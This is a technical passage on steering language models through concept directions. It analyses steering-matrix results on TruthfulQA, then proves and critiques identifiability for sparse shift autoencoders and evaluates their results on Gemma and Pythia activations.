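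The researchers tested steering matrices on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, where the model gets a question right if it assigns a true answer the highest probability. The KL divergence in the table measures how much the intervention changes next-token predictions on ordinary web text. The cross-entropy loss measures how well the model predicts such text, and lower is better.

| Intervention on LLaMA-7B | Accuracy | Cross-entropy loss | KL divergence |
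|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 2.16 | 0 |
| Random direction | 25.8% | 2.19 | 0.02 |
| Probe weights | 27.0% | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 28.8% ± 0.4 | 2.41 | 0.27 |
| Steering matrices | 29.5% ± 2 | 2.61 | 0.41 |

Steering matrices beat the fixed mean-difference vector by 0.7 percentage points, or about six of the 817 questions. The reported uncertainty of their result over three random seeds is almost three times as large as this gain. They also disturbed the model about 50% more, as measured by KL divergence. A stronger push with the fixed vector might have produced the same gain, so a fair comparison would set both methods to the same disturbance. It would also include a version with the similarity weights shuffled among the pairs, to check whether similarity to the prompt helps.

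The table suggests that prompt-dependent steering is practical. On this model, it was about as accurate as a fixed vector but disturbed the model more. Rajendran and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. It does not test Theorem 1, because it uses neither filtered datasets with varied combinations of atoms nor the contrastive algorithm.

Multiple-choice accuracy may also be a poor measure of what these interventions do. When Li and colleagues used only 5% of the questions to find directions, Inference-Time Intervention barely changed the model's multiple-choice accuracy, from 25.7% to 25.9%, but raised the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness of its written answers from 30.5% to 43.5%. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt did better on both measures, with 32.5% and 49.5%. Rajendran and colleagues evaluated only multiple-choice answers, partly because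 the standard way to grade written answers relied on fine-tuned versions of an OpenAI model that had been retired.

LLaMA-7B dates from 2023 and was not trained to follow instructions, so these figures are weak evidence about current models. Effects can differ greatly even between closely related models. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on instructions, Li and colleagues raised the combined score from 32.5% to 65.1%. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) builds on their method but still needs a separate labelled dataset for each concept. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) instead trains low-rank interventions on instruction-following models, with targets as specific as including a telephone number in the reply.

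Other successors stay closer to identifiability. Theorem 1 does not establish which human concept each recovered atom represents. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) addresses a similar gap by matching learned causal variables to human concepts with only a few labels. *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts* (2025) still uses activation differences but does not average them. It applies sparse shift autoencoders to pairs in which several unknown concepts change at once, including pairs of Llama-3.1 embeddings, so it does not need the unwanted changes to cancel out.

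## Sparse shift autoencoders: the model and the proof

Averaging activation differences gives a clean steering vector only if the unwanted changes cancel. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues instead look for structure in the individual differences. One example pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". The phrases differ in attractiveness, colour and finish, but not in shape or object. Subtracting one activation from the other therefore gives a blend of three concept directions, which can't be separated using this pair alone. Other pairs differ in other combinations of concepts. Joshi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, these combinations together determine every direction, even if nobody records which concepts changed in which pair. They first presented the method in 2025, in *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts*,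 and revised it in the 2026 paper on sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs).

### What subtraction removes

Let $c$ and $\tilde c$ be the concept values of two texts $x$ and $\tilde x$. Their difference $\delta^c = \tilde c - c$ is the concept shift, and the changed set $S$ contains the concepts for which it is not zero. In the example, $S$ contains attractiveness, colour and finish, if we treat each of them as a scale between two extremes. The changed set varies from pair to pair. Let $V$ be the set of all concepts that ever change in the dataset. If $z = Ac$, the difference between the two activations is

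$$\delta^z = f(\tilde x) - f(x) = A(\tilde c - c) = \sum_{k \in S} \delta^c_k\, a_k = A_V\,\delta^c_V ,$$

where $A_V$ keeps only the columns of $A$ that belong to concepts in $V$, and $\delta^c_V$ keeps the corresponding entries of the shift.

Every concept with the same value in both texts drops out of the difference, including concepts that nobody thought of. This helps because a model may represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Suppose there are three concepts in two dimensions, with $a_1 = (1,0)$, $a_2 = (0,1)$ and $a_3 = (1,1)$. The activation $(1,1)$ could come from a text with concepts 1 and 2 or from a text with only concept 3, so the activation does not determine the concept values. If concept 2 never changes within a pair, every difference has the form $\delta_1 a_1 + \delta_3 a_3$, and a difference of $(2,1)$ can only mean that concepts 1 and 3 each rose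 by one unit. In general, Joshi and colleagues require $A_V$, but not the full matrix $A$, to be injective, meaning that the directions of the concepts in $V$ are linearly independent.

However, the method cannot recover directions for concepts outside $V$. If every text in the dataset describes a round object, the differences contain no information about a direction for shape. The size of $V$ also depends on how the analyst pairs the texts. Joshi and colleagues suggest pairing prompts from a dataset at random in practice. $V$ then includes every concept that varies across the dataset, and the number of these concepts must not exceed the number of dimensions.

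Fixed concepts cancel only because the activations are linear in the concepts. If French and formality interacted, the difference between a French and an English text would depend on how formal the two texts are, even if they are equally formal. Joshi and colleagues also argue in the opposite direction. Suppose that a given concept shift always adds the same vector to the activation, whatever the starting text:

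$$q(c + \delta) = q(c) + \delta^z .$$

Differentiating with respect to $c$ removes the constant vector $\delta^z$, so the derivative of $q$ is the same at $c + \delta$ as at $c$. If shifts vary enough, the derivative must be the same everywhere, which makes $q$ linear up to a constant. Anyone who expects a fixed steering vector to work equally well on every text is therefore assuming this linearity.

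### Earlier work on pairs

The idea of learning from pairs comes from research on images. According to Francesco Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), the best methods of the time needed images in annotated groups, and some required the images in a group to differ in exactly one factor. Real data rarely come in this form. Between two neighbouring frames of a video of a robot arm, for example, several joints may have moved and the lighting may have changed.

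*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) therefore studies pairs of images in which an unknown subset of factors has changed. In its model, the second image has the same values as the first for a random subset of factors and newly sampled values for the rest. To simplify the presentation, the paper fixes the number of changed factors, $k$, but it also gives a strategy for data in which $k$ varies. According to *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023), the advance over methods with group labels is that the analyst needs to know only how many factors differ between the two images, not which ones.

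Two papers from 2022 developed the idea within causal representation learning. Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*, studied pairs that differ by a sparse change in the latent variables. Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Causal Representation Learning*, studied pairs observed before and after an unknown intervention. Joshi and colleagues place their work in this line but focus on shifts in several concepts at once. Their function is also easier to invert than those in work on images, because the linear assumption reduces it to a matrix.

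### The autoencoder

An autoencoder has two parts, an encoder that turns its input into a code and a decoder that reconstructs the input from the code. An SSAE receives the difference $\delta^z$ as its input, and both parts are affine:

$$\hat\delta = r(\delta^z) = W_e(\delta^z - b_d) + b_e , \qquad q(\hat\delta) = W_d\,\hat\delta + b_d .$$

In the theory, the code $\hat\delta$ has one entry for each concept in $V$. Ordinary sparse autoencoders apply a nonlinear function to the code, such as replacing negative entries with zero, and usually have many more code entries than input dimensions. An SSAE in this form has neither feature. Training minimises the reconstruction error under a limit on the number of nonzero entries in the code:

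$$\min_{r,q}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\delta^z - q(r(\delta^z))\big\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\|r(\delta^z)\|_0 \le \beta .$$

The expression $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts nonzero entries. For the proof, Joshi and colleagues set $\beta = \mathbb{E}\|\delta^c_V\|_0$, the average number of concepts that change in a pair. An analyst with real text doesn't know this number, so they have to choose $\beta$ another way. A count is also unsuitable for gradient descent, so in training Joshi and colleagues limit the sum of absolute values instead.

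The proofs treat the encoder and decoder as matrices and ignore the vectors $b_e$ and $b_d$. This makes no difference if the sizes of the shifts vary continuously, because a constant offset then cannot make the code sparser. It can matter in a very uniform dataset. For example, if every pair changes only from English to French, and always by the same amount, the decoder could store the entire shift in $b_d$ and reconstruct every pair from a code of zeros. No column of $W_d$ would then have to represent language.

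### What reconstruction alone determines

Proposition 1 of Joshi and colleagues shows what the autoencoder learns without the sparsity constraint. It assumes that activations are linear in the concepts, that $A_V$ is injective, and that the data contain $|V|$ linearly independent concept shifts. The encoder matrix is $R$ and the decoder matrix is $Q$.

The true solution reconstructs every difference perfectly. Its decoder is $A_V$ and its encoder is the pseudoinverse $A_V^+$, which satisfies $A_V^+ A_V = I$. Since an error of zero is attainable, every optimal pair of matrices must attain it:

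$$A_V\,\delta = QR\,A_V\,\delta$$

for every concept shift $\delta$ in the data. Putting $|V|$ linearly independent shifts into the columns of an invertible matrix $C$ gives $A_V C = QRA_V C$. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ from the right leaves

$$A_V = Q\,(RA_V) .$$

The matrix $L = RA_V$ is square. It is also injective, because otherwise the right-hand side could not equal the injective matrix $A_V$, and an injective square matrix is invertible. This gives

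$$\hat\delta = L\,\delta^c_V , \qquad Q = A_V L^{-1} .$$

The code is an invertible linear transformation $L$ of the true concept shift, a property called linear identifiability. Conversely, any invertible $L$ gives perfect reconstruction, because the decoder's $L^{-1}$ undoes the encoder's $L$. Without a sparsity constraint, the autoencoder therefore finds the subspace that contains the differences but not the concept directions within it. Principal component analysis would find the same subspace.

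Linear identification is not enough for steering, because each decoder column may still blend several concepts. In the frames example, one column could combine pink with matte and another pink with metallic. Separating the concepts would require pairs that differ in only one concept, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Two conditions on the pairs

Proposition 2 adds the sparsity constraint and concludes that $L$ is a permutation-scaling matrix. It needs two further conditions.

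- For every ordered pair of concepts $i$ and $j$ in $V$, some of the text pairs change $i$ but not $j$.
- Among the text pairs with a given changed set $S$, the sizes of the changes have a continuous joint density.

Both conditions come from Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*. They write the first as

$$\bigcup_{S \,:\, j \notin S} S = V \setminus \{j\} \quad\text{for every } j ,$$

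where the union runs over all changed sets that occur with positive probability. In words, the changed sets that leave out $j$ must together contain all the other concepts. The theorem of Rajendran and colleagues makes the same demand of its environments, where some collector has to filter on $i$ without filtering on $j$.

This condition can hold even when no text pair isolates a concept and the changes are not sparse in the everyday sense. For example, six changed sets are enough for 20 concepts. There are exactly 20 ways to choose three of the six sets, so we can assign a different choice to each concept and include the concept in only those three sets. No choice of three contains another, so for any two concepts, some set includes the first but not the second. Each text pair then changes 10 of the 20 concepts.

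Lachapelle and colleagues also bound the probability that the condition fails by chance. If $m$ concepts each belong to a changed set with probability $p$, independently of one another, and we draw $T$ such sets, the probability of failure is at most

$$m(m-1)\,\big(1 - p(1-p)\big)^T .$$

With 10 concepts, $p = 0.2$ and 50 sets, the bound is about 1.5%. This is optimistic for text because the bound assumes independence. If French and formality nearly always change together, an analyst may need far more pairs to find one in which only French has changed.

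The continuity condition prevents accidental cancellations. Lachapelle and colleagues use a slightly weaker version, in which every fixed linear combination of the changes in $S$ must be nonzero with probability 1, unless all its coefficients are zero. Any distribution with a density satisfies this, and so does a uniform distribution over the surface of a sphere centred at zero, which has no density in the surrounding space. The condition fails if two changes are always proportional. For example, if formality always changes by exactly 0.4 times as much as French, the combination $\delta_{\text{formal}} - 0.4\,\delta_{\text{French}}$ is always zero. The condition can also fail if the changes take only a few values.

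Neither condition requires the concepts to be independent. French and formality may often change together, and by strongly correlated amounts, as long as there are exceptions. Classical results on dictionary learning instead restrict the angles between the directions, a restriction that Joshi and colleagues consider a poor fit for correlated concepts in language models.

### Why mixing adds nonzero entries

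The proof of Proposition 2 relies on a counting lemma. Suppose $\delta$ is a random vector satisfying both conditions and $L$ is an invertible matrix. If $L\delta$ has, on average, no more nonzero entries than $\delta$, then $L$ is a permutation-scaling matrix.

The argument comes from a longer proof by Lachapelle and colleagues about multi-task learning, where many prediction tasks share one set of learned features and each task needs only a few of them. The sparse vector in their proof contains a task's weights on the features, whereas in an SSAE it is the concept shift. If the learned features are mixtures of the true ones, a task that needs two true features may have to use five learned ones, so requiring sparse weights favours the unmixed features.

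To count the nonzero entries, let $N_j$ be the set of concepts with a nonzero coefficient in row $j$ of $L$. Entry $j$ of the code is then

$$\hat\delta_j = \sum_{i \in N_j \cap S} L_{ji}\,\delta_i .$$

If none of the concepts in $N_j$ has changed, this is zero. If at least one has changed, the continuity condition ensures that the sum is nonzero with probability 1. The average numbers of nonzero entries in the true shift and in the code are therefore

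$$\mathbb{E}\|\delta\|_0 = \sum_j P(j \in S) , \qquad \mathbb{E}\|L\delta\|_0 = \sum_j P(S \cap N_j \neq \emptyset) .$$

The next step matches code entries to concepts. The determinant of $L$ is a sum of products, each of which takes one entry from every row and every column. Since $L$ is invertible, the determinant isn't zero, so at least one of these products contains no zero factor. That product pairs each row with a different concept on which the row depends. After reordering the rows accordingly, $j$ belongs to $N_j$ for every $j$. Code entry $j$ is then nonzero whenever concept $j$ changes, and perhaps at other times as well. Subtracting the two averages gives

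$$\mathbb{E}\|L\delta\|_0 - \mathbb{E}\|\delta\|_0 = \sum_j P\big(j \notin S \ \text{ and }\ S \cap N_j \neq \emptyset\big) .$$

Every term on the right is nonnegative, so no invertible $L$ produces a sparser code than the true one. Suppose row $j$ also depends on another concept $i$. The term for row $j$ is then at least $P(i \in S,\ j \notin S)$, the probability that $i$ changes without $j$. The first condition makes this probability positive, so the code violates the constraint. Each row must therefore depend on exactly one concept, which completes the proof.

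The formula also shows how much sparser the true code is than a mixed one. Suppose that 98% of pairs change both French and formality, 1% change only French and 1% change only formality. Both conditions can hold, so with infinite data the SSAE recovers the two directions. But adding French to the code entry for formality adds only 0.01 nonzero entries per pair to the true code's 1.98. If the analyst sets $\beta$ just 1% too high, the constraint permits the mixture. In principle, the analyst could avoid this by looking for the sparsest code that reconstructs the data perfectly. The lemma implies that this is the true code, so the analyst wouldn't need to know $\beta$.

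The same argument shows that the number of concepts need not be known exactly. If the code has more entries than $V$ has concepts, the encoder's matrix $L$ has more than $|V|$ rows, and we can choose $|V|$ of them that form an invertible matrix. By the lemma, these rows already produce at least as many nonzero entries as the constraint allows. The remaining entries must therefore always be zero, and their decoder columns are arbitrary. This extension again requires the exact value of $\beta$ and a true count of nonzero entries. Joshi and colleagues themselves assume that the code has $|V|$ entries.

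### Why the map has to be linear

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Sparsity Principle for Partially Observable Causal Representation Learning*, applied the same lemma to scenes that are only partly visible. In their example, a fixed camera photographs a car park on different days. Each photograph shows only some of the cars, and the aim is to recover those cars' positions. A missing car contributes a zero, much as an unchanged concept does in a shift. For linear mixing, they prove that perfect reconstruction and a sparsity constraint recover the variables up to order and scale. This holds even if which cars are visible depends on the cars' positions.

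They also show that the result fails for nonlinear mixing. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be two independent standard Gaussian variables, each of which is present or replaced by zero with equal probability. After simplification, their mixing function is

$$x_1 = 2\sinh\!\left(\tfrac{u_1}{\sqrt2}\right)\cosh\!\left(\tfrac{u_2}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad x_2 = 2\sinh\!\left(\tfrac{u_2}{\sqrt2}\right)\cosh\!\left(\tfrac{u_1}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

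The hyperbolic cosine is never zero, so $x_1$ is zero exactly when $u_1$ is, and likewise for $x_2$. An encoder that copies the observations therefore reconstructs them perfectly, with a code exactly as sparse as $u$. But $x_1$ is also scaled by a factor that grows with $|u_2|$. Counting nonzero entries can show which variables are present, but not whether one amplifies another. An interaction between French and formality could have a similar effect in activations, so the guarantee for SSAEs depends on the linear assumption at this stage as well as when fixed concepts cancel.

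### Decoder columns as steering vectors

If $L$ is a permutation-scaling matrix, so is its inverse, and the decoder $Q = A_V L^{-1}$ contains the true concept directions in some order and at some scale. Let column $k$ be $\lambda a_i$, where $i$ is the concept that it represents. Adding $\alpha$ times this column to an activation gives

$$z + \alpha\lambda\, a_i = A\,(c + \alpha\lambda\, e_i) ,$$

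where $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The right-hand side is the activation of a text in which only concept $i$ has changed, provided that such a text can exist.

The sign of $\lambda$ is unknown, so a column for language may point from English to French or from French to English. The theorem also doesn't show which concept each column represents. Joshi and colleagues suggest adding the columns one at a time, generating text with each, and looking at what changes. This takes some work, but much less than collecting pairs for each concept separately, and it doesn't require knowing in advance which concepts to look for.

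An SSAE identifies the steering vector itself, in every dimension of the activation, up to scale and sign, whereas the theorem of Rajendran and colleagues identifies reading directions and leaves much of each steering vector undetermined. The SSAE's encoder is not fully determined, because the data constrain the rows of $R$, which act as reading directions, only on the subspace that $A_V$ spans. Two optimal encoders can agree on every difference in the dataset and still give different outputs for a single activation, which also contains contributions from concepts outside $V$. The encoder can therefore show that a text is more formal than its partner, but the proof does not support using it to measure how formal one text is.

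### Three small examples

The following three examples do not come from the papers, but simple counting is enough to check them. The first has three concepts and changed sets $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, all equally frequent, with changes of continuously varying size. The true code has two nonzero entries in every pair. Now mix concept 2 into the first entry:

$$\hat\delta = (\delta_1 + \delta_2,\ \delta_2,\ \delta_3) .$$

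The first entry is nonzero for all three changed sets, and each of the others is nonzero for two of them. The average number of nonzero entries is $1 + \tfrac23 + \tfrac23 = \tfrac73$, so the true code is sparser even though no pair changes only one concept. The average is $\tfrac13$ higher than the true code's because concept 2 changes without concept 1 in the set $\{2,3\}$.

Inverting the mixing matrix shows that the decoder columns are $a_1$, $a_2 - a_1$ and $a_3$. The first entry of the code also depends on concept 2, but the first steering vector is still correct. The second steering vector is wrong because adding it raises concept 2 and lowers concept 1.

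In the second example, the only changed sets are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3\}$. The code $(\delta_1 + \delta_2,\ \delta_1 - \delta_2,\ \delta_3)$ has two nonzero entries when concepts 1 and 2 change and one when concept 3 changes, the same as the true code. No other invertible mixture of concepts 1 and 2 is sparser, and most have the same number of nonzero entries, so the constraint cannot separate concepts 1 and 2. Concept 3 is still identifiable, because mixing it with either of the others would add nonzero entries.

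Xu and colleagues conjecture that blocks of variables remain identifiable when the first condition fails, and Lachapelle and colleagues expect a similar partial result. *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2022) shows which variables stay mixed in a related setting, where the sparsity is in how variables affect one another over time. For linear maps with continuous changes, the lemma already shows which variables stay mixed, since code entry $j$ can include concept $i$ without reducing sparsity only if $i$ never changes without $j$.

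This relation can hold in only one direction. Suppose that some pairs change formality alone and others change both formality and French, but none changes French alone. The entry for formality may then include French, while the entry for French must depend on French alone. If the code is $(\delta_{\text{formal}} + \lambda\,\delta_{\text{French}},\ \delta_{\text{French}})$, the decoder columns are $a_{\text{formal}}$ and $a_{\text{French}} - \lambda\, a_{\text{formal}}$. Only the second column depends on $\lambda$, so the data determine the steering vector for formality but not the one for French.

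The third example satisfies the first condition and violates continuity. Two concepts change by $+1$ or $-1$. The changed sets $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$ each occur with probability $p$, and both concepts change in all other pairs. The average number of nonzero entries in the true code is

$$2p \cdot 1 + (1 - 2p)\cdot 2 = 2 - 2p .$$

Compare this with the code $(\delta_1 + \delta_2,\ \delta_1 - \delta_2)$. If only one concept changes, both entries are nonzero. If both change, they do so either in the same direction, which makes the second entry zero, or in opposite directions, which makes the first entry zero. The average is

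$$2p \cdot 2 + (1 - 2p)\cdot 1 = 1 + 2p .$$

For $p < \tfrac14$, the mixed code is sparser. At $p = 0.1$, it has 1.2 nonzero entries on average, while the true code has 1.8. The mixed code's decoder columns are $(a_1 + a_2)/2$ and $(a_1 - a_2)/2$, which, up to scale and sign, are the same 45-degree mixtures that made two Gaussian concepts unidentifiable. If the changes were continuous, the sum and the difference would almost never be zero, so the mixed code would almost always have two nonzero entries, and the true code would be sparser on average for every positive $p$.

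Lachapelle and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind for the three changed sets in the first example. If every change equals 1, the shifts are $(1,1,0)$, $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$. They construct a matrix with no zero entries that still maps each shift to a code with two nonzero entries, as many as the true shift has. Even sparser codes are possible. The three shifts are linearly independent, so some invertible matrix maps each of them to a code with a single nonzero entry. The decoder columns are then $a_1 + a_2$, $a_1 + a_3$ and $a_2 + a_3$, and the autoencoder would learn one direction for each type of pair instead of one for each concept.

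### Two-valued concepts

These failures matter for language models because the linear assumption is most plausible for concepts with two values, such as whether a text is in English or French. If switching language always moves the activation by the same vector, the size of the change doesn't vary, and the continuity condition fails. The condition could still hold if concept values are log-odds, as in the analysis by Liu and colleagues. Some texts indicate more strongly than others that French comes next, so switching from English to French would change the log-odds by different amounts.

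However, that reading makes the other condition hard to satisfy. Two texts in the same language would rarely have exactly the same log-odds for French, so almost every concept would change a little in almost every pair, but the lemma requires some of these changes to be exactly zero. Together, the two conditions describe concepts that either stay exactly the same or change by a continuously varying amount. Cars in a car park fit this description, since a car is either absent or parked at some position, but properties of text fit it only approximately.

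Small variations in the size of the changes would satisfy the theorem, but they may not help an autoencoder in training. An entry of 0.01 adds as much to the count $\|\cdot\|_0$ as an entry of 1, but only a hundredth as much to a sum of absolute values. In the third example with $p = 0.1$, if $a_1$ and $a_2$ are orthogonal and all decoder columns have length 1, the average sum of absolute values is 1.8 for the true code and 1.41 for the mixed one. A little noise around $+1$ and $-1$ would hardly change either figure. If the changes instead follow independent standard Gaussian distributions, the true code has the lower average, at 1.44 compared with 1.50 for the mixed one.

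## How sparse shift autoencoders perform

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues train every SSAE in their experiments using the sum of absolute values, which can favour a different code from the count of nonzero entries used in the theorem. For language models, they also use codes with many more entries than there are concepts, whereas the proof assumes one entry per concept. The experiments therefore test a close variant of the theorem's method. This variant recovers concepts almost perfectly on synthetic data, but its results on language models depend heavily on the dataset and the model.

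### From the theorem to a trainable method

For $N$ pairs and a code with $K$ entries, the training problem is

$$\min_{r,q}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{\|\delta^z_i - q(r(\delta^z_i))\|_2^2}{\|\delta^z_i\|_2^2} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{i=1}^N \|r(\delta^z_i)\|_1 \le \beta .$$

Dividing each error by the squared length of the difference prevents pairs with large differences from dominating. Most sparse autoencoders add a fixed multiple of the sum of the code's absolute values to the loss, and an analyst has to find a good multiple by trial and error. Joshi and colleagues instead use a Lagrangian solver, which raises the multiple during training when the code exceeds a limit, $\beta$, and lowers it when the code is below that limit. The analyst chooses $\beta$ and so limits the code directly.

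With this constraint alone, the autoencoder could meet any limit without becoming sparser, because halving every code entry and doubling every decoder column gives the same reconstruction with half the sum of absolute values. To prevent this, the researchers rescale every decoder column to length 1 after each training step.

The researchers also apply layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides the result by their standard deviation. Normalising the encoder's input has little effect on the theory, because subtracting the mean is linear and the division rescales all the concept changes in a pair by the same factor, so the same concepts still have nonzero changes. But the researchers also normalise after the encoder, which means the encoder is no longer affine, and the proof requires it to be. Subtracting the mean also gives a code with a single nonzero entry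 small values everywhere else.

Reconstruction error is a poor guide for choosing the learning rate and $\beta$ because a mixed code can reconstruct the data as well as the true one, and using concept labels would defeat the purpose of an unsupervised method. Joshi and colleagues therefore choose the settings that produce the most similar representations across training runs. For each setting, they train five SSAEs from different random seeds, compute the MCC between the learned representations for each of the ten pairs of runs, and take the median as the Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR) score. The score was highest at $\beta = 0.1$ on one dataset and 0.2 on another, and settings with high UDR scores typically also had high MCCs.

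Agreement between seeds shows that training is reproducible, but the runs could all converge to the same wrong answer. In the earlier example with changes of $+1$ and $-1$, the mixture of two concepts was sparser than the true code when most pairs changed both. Every seed could then produce the same mixture, which would give a perfect UDR score. The score also doesn't recover the theorem's $\beta$, the average number of concepts that change in a pair. A limit on absolute values has different units from $\beta$, and no formula converts one into the other when the sizes of the changes are unknown.

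### Synthetic concepts

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data for which the true concept shifts were known. They drew the shifts from uniform distributions and multiplied them by a dense matrix to produce artificial activation differences. The MCC was 0.999 with three concepts, of which at most two changed in a pair, and 0.993 with ten concepts, of which at most seven changed. An affine baseline, apparently the same autoencoder without the sparsity constraint, scored 0.87 and 0.77 on the same datasets.

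The two propositions predict this gap. The result also shows that the sum of absolute values can replace the count, even when a pair changes most of the concepts. But the artificial data are exactly linear, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously, as the theorem requires, so the result is little evidence of whether text has these properties.

### Word pairs and real text

For the main experiments, the researchers used final-layer activations from two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. They wrote four sets of word pairs and labelled each set with the number of concepts that vary across it and the largest number that change within one pair.

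- LANG(1,1) pairs English words for household objects with their French translations.
- GENDER(1,1) contains pairs such as "king" and "queen".
- BINARY(2,2) has equal numbers of pairs that change only gender, only language, and both.
- CORR(2,1) contains names of occupations, with equal numbers of English–French and English–German pairs.

Four existing datasets supply longer texts. The TruthfulQA, sycophancy and refusal datasets contain contrasting prompts or answers, and Bias in Bios contains short biographies labelled with gender and profession.

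The table compares SSAEs with linear probes, which learn from labels, and with sparse autoencoders that other groups had trained on large text collections (GemmaScope for Gemma and PythiaSAE for Pythia). All scores are MCCs.

| Dataset | SSAE (Gemma) | GemmaScope | Probe (Gemma) | SSAE (Pythia) | PythiaSAE | Probe (Pythia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LANG(1,1) | 0.91 ± 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
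| GENDER(1,1) | 0.90 ± 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.73 ± 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| BINARY(2,2) | 0.89 ± 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| CORR(2,1) | 0.90 ± 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.71 ± 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 ± 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.70 ± 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 ± 0.05 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.43 ± 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Refusal | 0.62 ± 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.48 ± 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
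| Bias in Bios | 0.82 ± 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.79 ± 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

On Gemma, the SSAE has the highest score of any unsupervised method on every dataset. The most striking difference is on CORR(2,1), where the SSAE scores 0.90 and GemmaScope scores 0.58. Joshi and colleagues also trained three types of sparse autoencoder from scratch, which scored between 0.50 and 0.55 on that dataset. They present these results as evidence that SSAEs can separate correlated concepts.

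However, each pair in CORR(2,1) changes only one of the two concepts. The concepts are related because both differences involve English. If English, French and German had perpendicular directions of equal length, the French-minus-English and German-minus-English vectors would have a cosine of 0.5. The dataset tests whether a method can separate two directions that are not perpendicular, using pairs that each isolate one of them. SSAEs are meant to make such pairs unnecessary. Among the word-pair sets, only BINARY(2,2) includes pairs that change more than one concept, and there the SSAE scores 0.05 higher than GemmaScope.

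The SSAE also loses its large advantage on Pythia, where it scores 0.71 on CORR(2,1) and PythiaSAE scores 0.70. The SSAE's guarantee does not depend on the language model, and PythiaSAE scores almost as well without one, so the theory alone cannot explain GemmaScope's poor result.

On the longer texts, the SSAE's lead on Gemma ranges from 0.01 on refusal to 0.08 on Bias in Bios, where its score varies by 0.21 between runs. On Pythia, it has the lowest score of any method on sycophancy. Probes do much better on most of these datasets. On Gemma, they score 0.90 on refusal and 1.00 on sycophancy, compared with 0.62 and 0.71 for the SSAE. The final layer therefore contains a direction that detects sycophancy almost perfectly on these examples, but the SSAE does not find it. An analyst who already has labels for a concept would do better to use them.

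The exact relation between these scores and the theorem is unclear. In GENDER(1,1), the printed examples all go from masculine to feminine. If the concept changes by the same amount in every pair, the shift is constant and cannot correlate with anything, so the score must have been computed from the labels of individual texts. The theorem does not cover reading concepts from single texts, so the table may underestimate SSAEs.

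The score also seems to have changed between versions of the paper. The 2025 version, *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts*, used activations from Llama-3.1, and its workshop poster mentions MCCs between the decoders of two trained models. Like UDR, such a score measures reproducibility. A comparison with GemmaScope, a fixed set of autoencoders, requires a score based on labels instead. The 2026 version also adds the two smaller models, three of the four datasets of longer texts, and a test on generated text.

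The tables include no comparison that isolates the effect of training on activation differences. SSAEs differ from the other autoencoders in their training data, their encoder and how they enforce sparsity. Testing an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the same differences, or an SSAE without the sparsity constraint, would show which of these matters on real activations.

### Small datasets and narrow margins

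BINARY(2,2) comes closest to testing what the theorem promises, but its balance of pairs helps the SSAE. Take the earlier example of two concepts with perpendicular directions and changes of $+1$ or $-1$. When a third of the pairs change only gender, a third only language and a third both, the true code has an average sum of absolute values of

$$\tfrac13\cdot1+\tfrac13\cdot1+\tfrac13\cdot2 \approx 1.33 .$$

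For the 45-degree mixture the sum is 1.41 in every pair, so the true code's average is about 6% lower. If gender alone and language alone each changed in less than 29% of the pairs, the mixture would have the lower average. Those shares could easily be that low in real text when two concepts tend to change together.

The small size of the datasets is another problem. The word-pair sets have about 100 to 200 samples each, while Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and Joshi and colleagues make the code as wide as the activation. Each word contributes something distinct to an activation, so the differences in such a small dataset are almost certainly linearly independent. An encoder can then give every training pair its own code entry, and the corresponding decoder column can be that pair's difference rescaled to length 1.

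This solution reconstructs the training data perfectly and uses one nonzero entry per pair. It also has the smallest possible sum of absolute values. If a difference $\delta^z$ is a sum $\sum_j \hat\delta_j d_j$ of decoder columns $d_j$ of length 1, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|\delta^z\| \le \sum_j |\hat\delta_j| ,$$

and a column reserved for the pair achieves equality. The training objective therefore rewards memorising the pairs at least as much as finding the concepts. The theorem rules this out by assuming unlimited data and a code with only $|V|$ entries.

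Gradient descent may never find the memorised solution, and the experiments don't show whether it does. Counting the nonzero code entries on new pairs would be a simple check, since codes that are sparse only on the training pairs would suggest memorisation. The researchers report near-zero reconstruction error for their SSAEs, but this can't show whether the SSAEs memorised the training pairs, and they describe it as only a sanity check.

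### Steering accuracy and transfer

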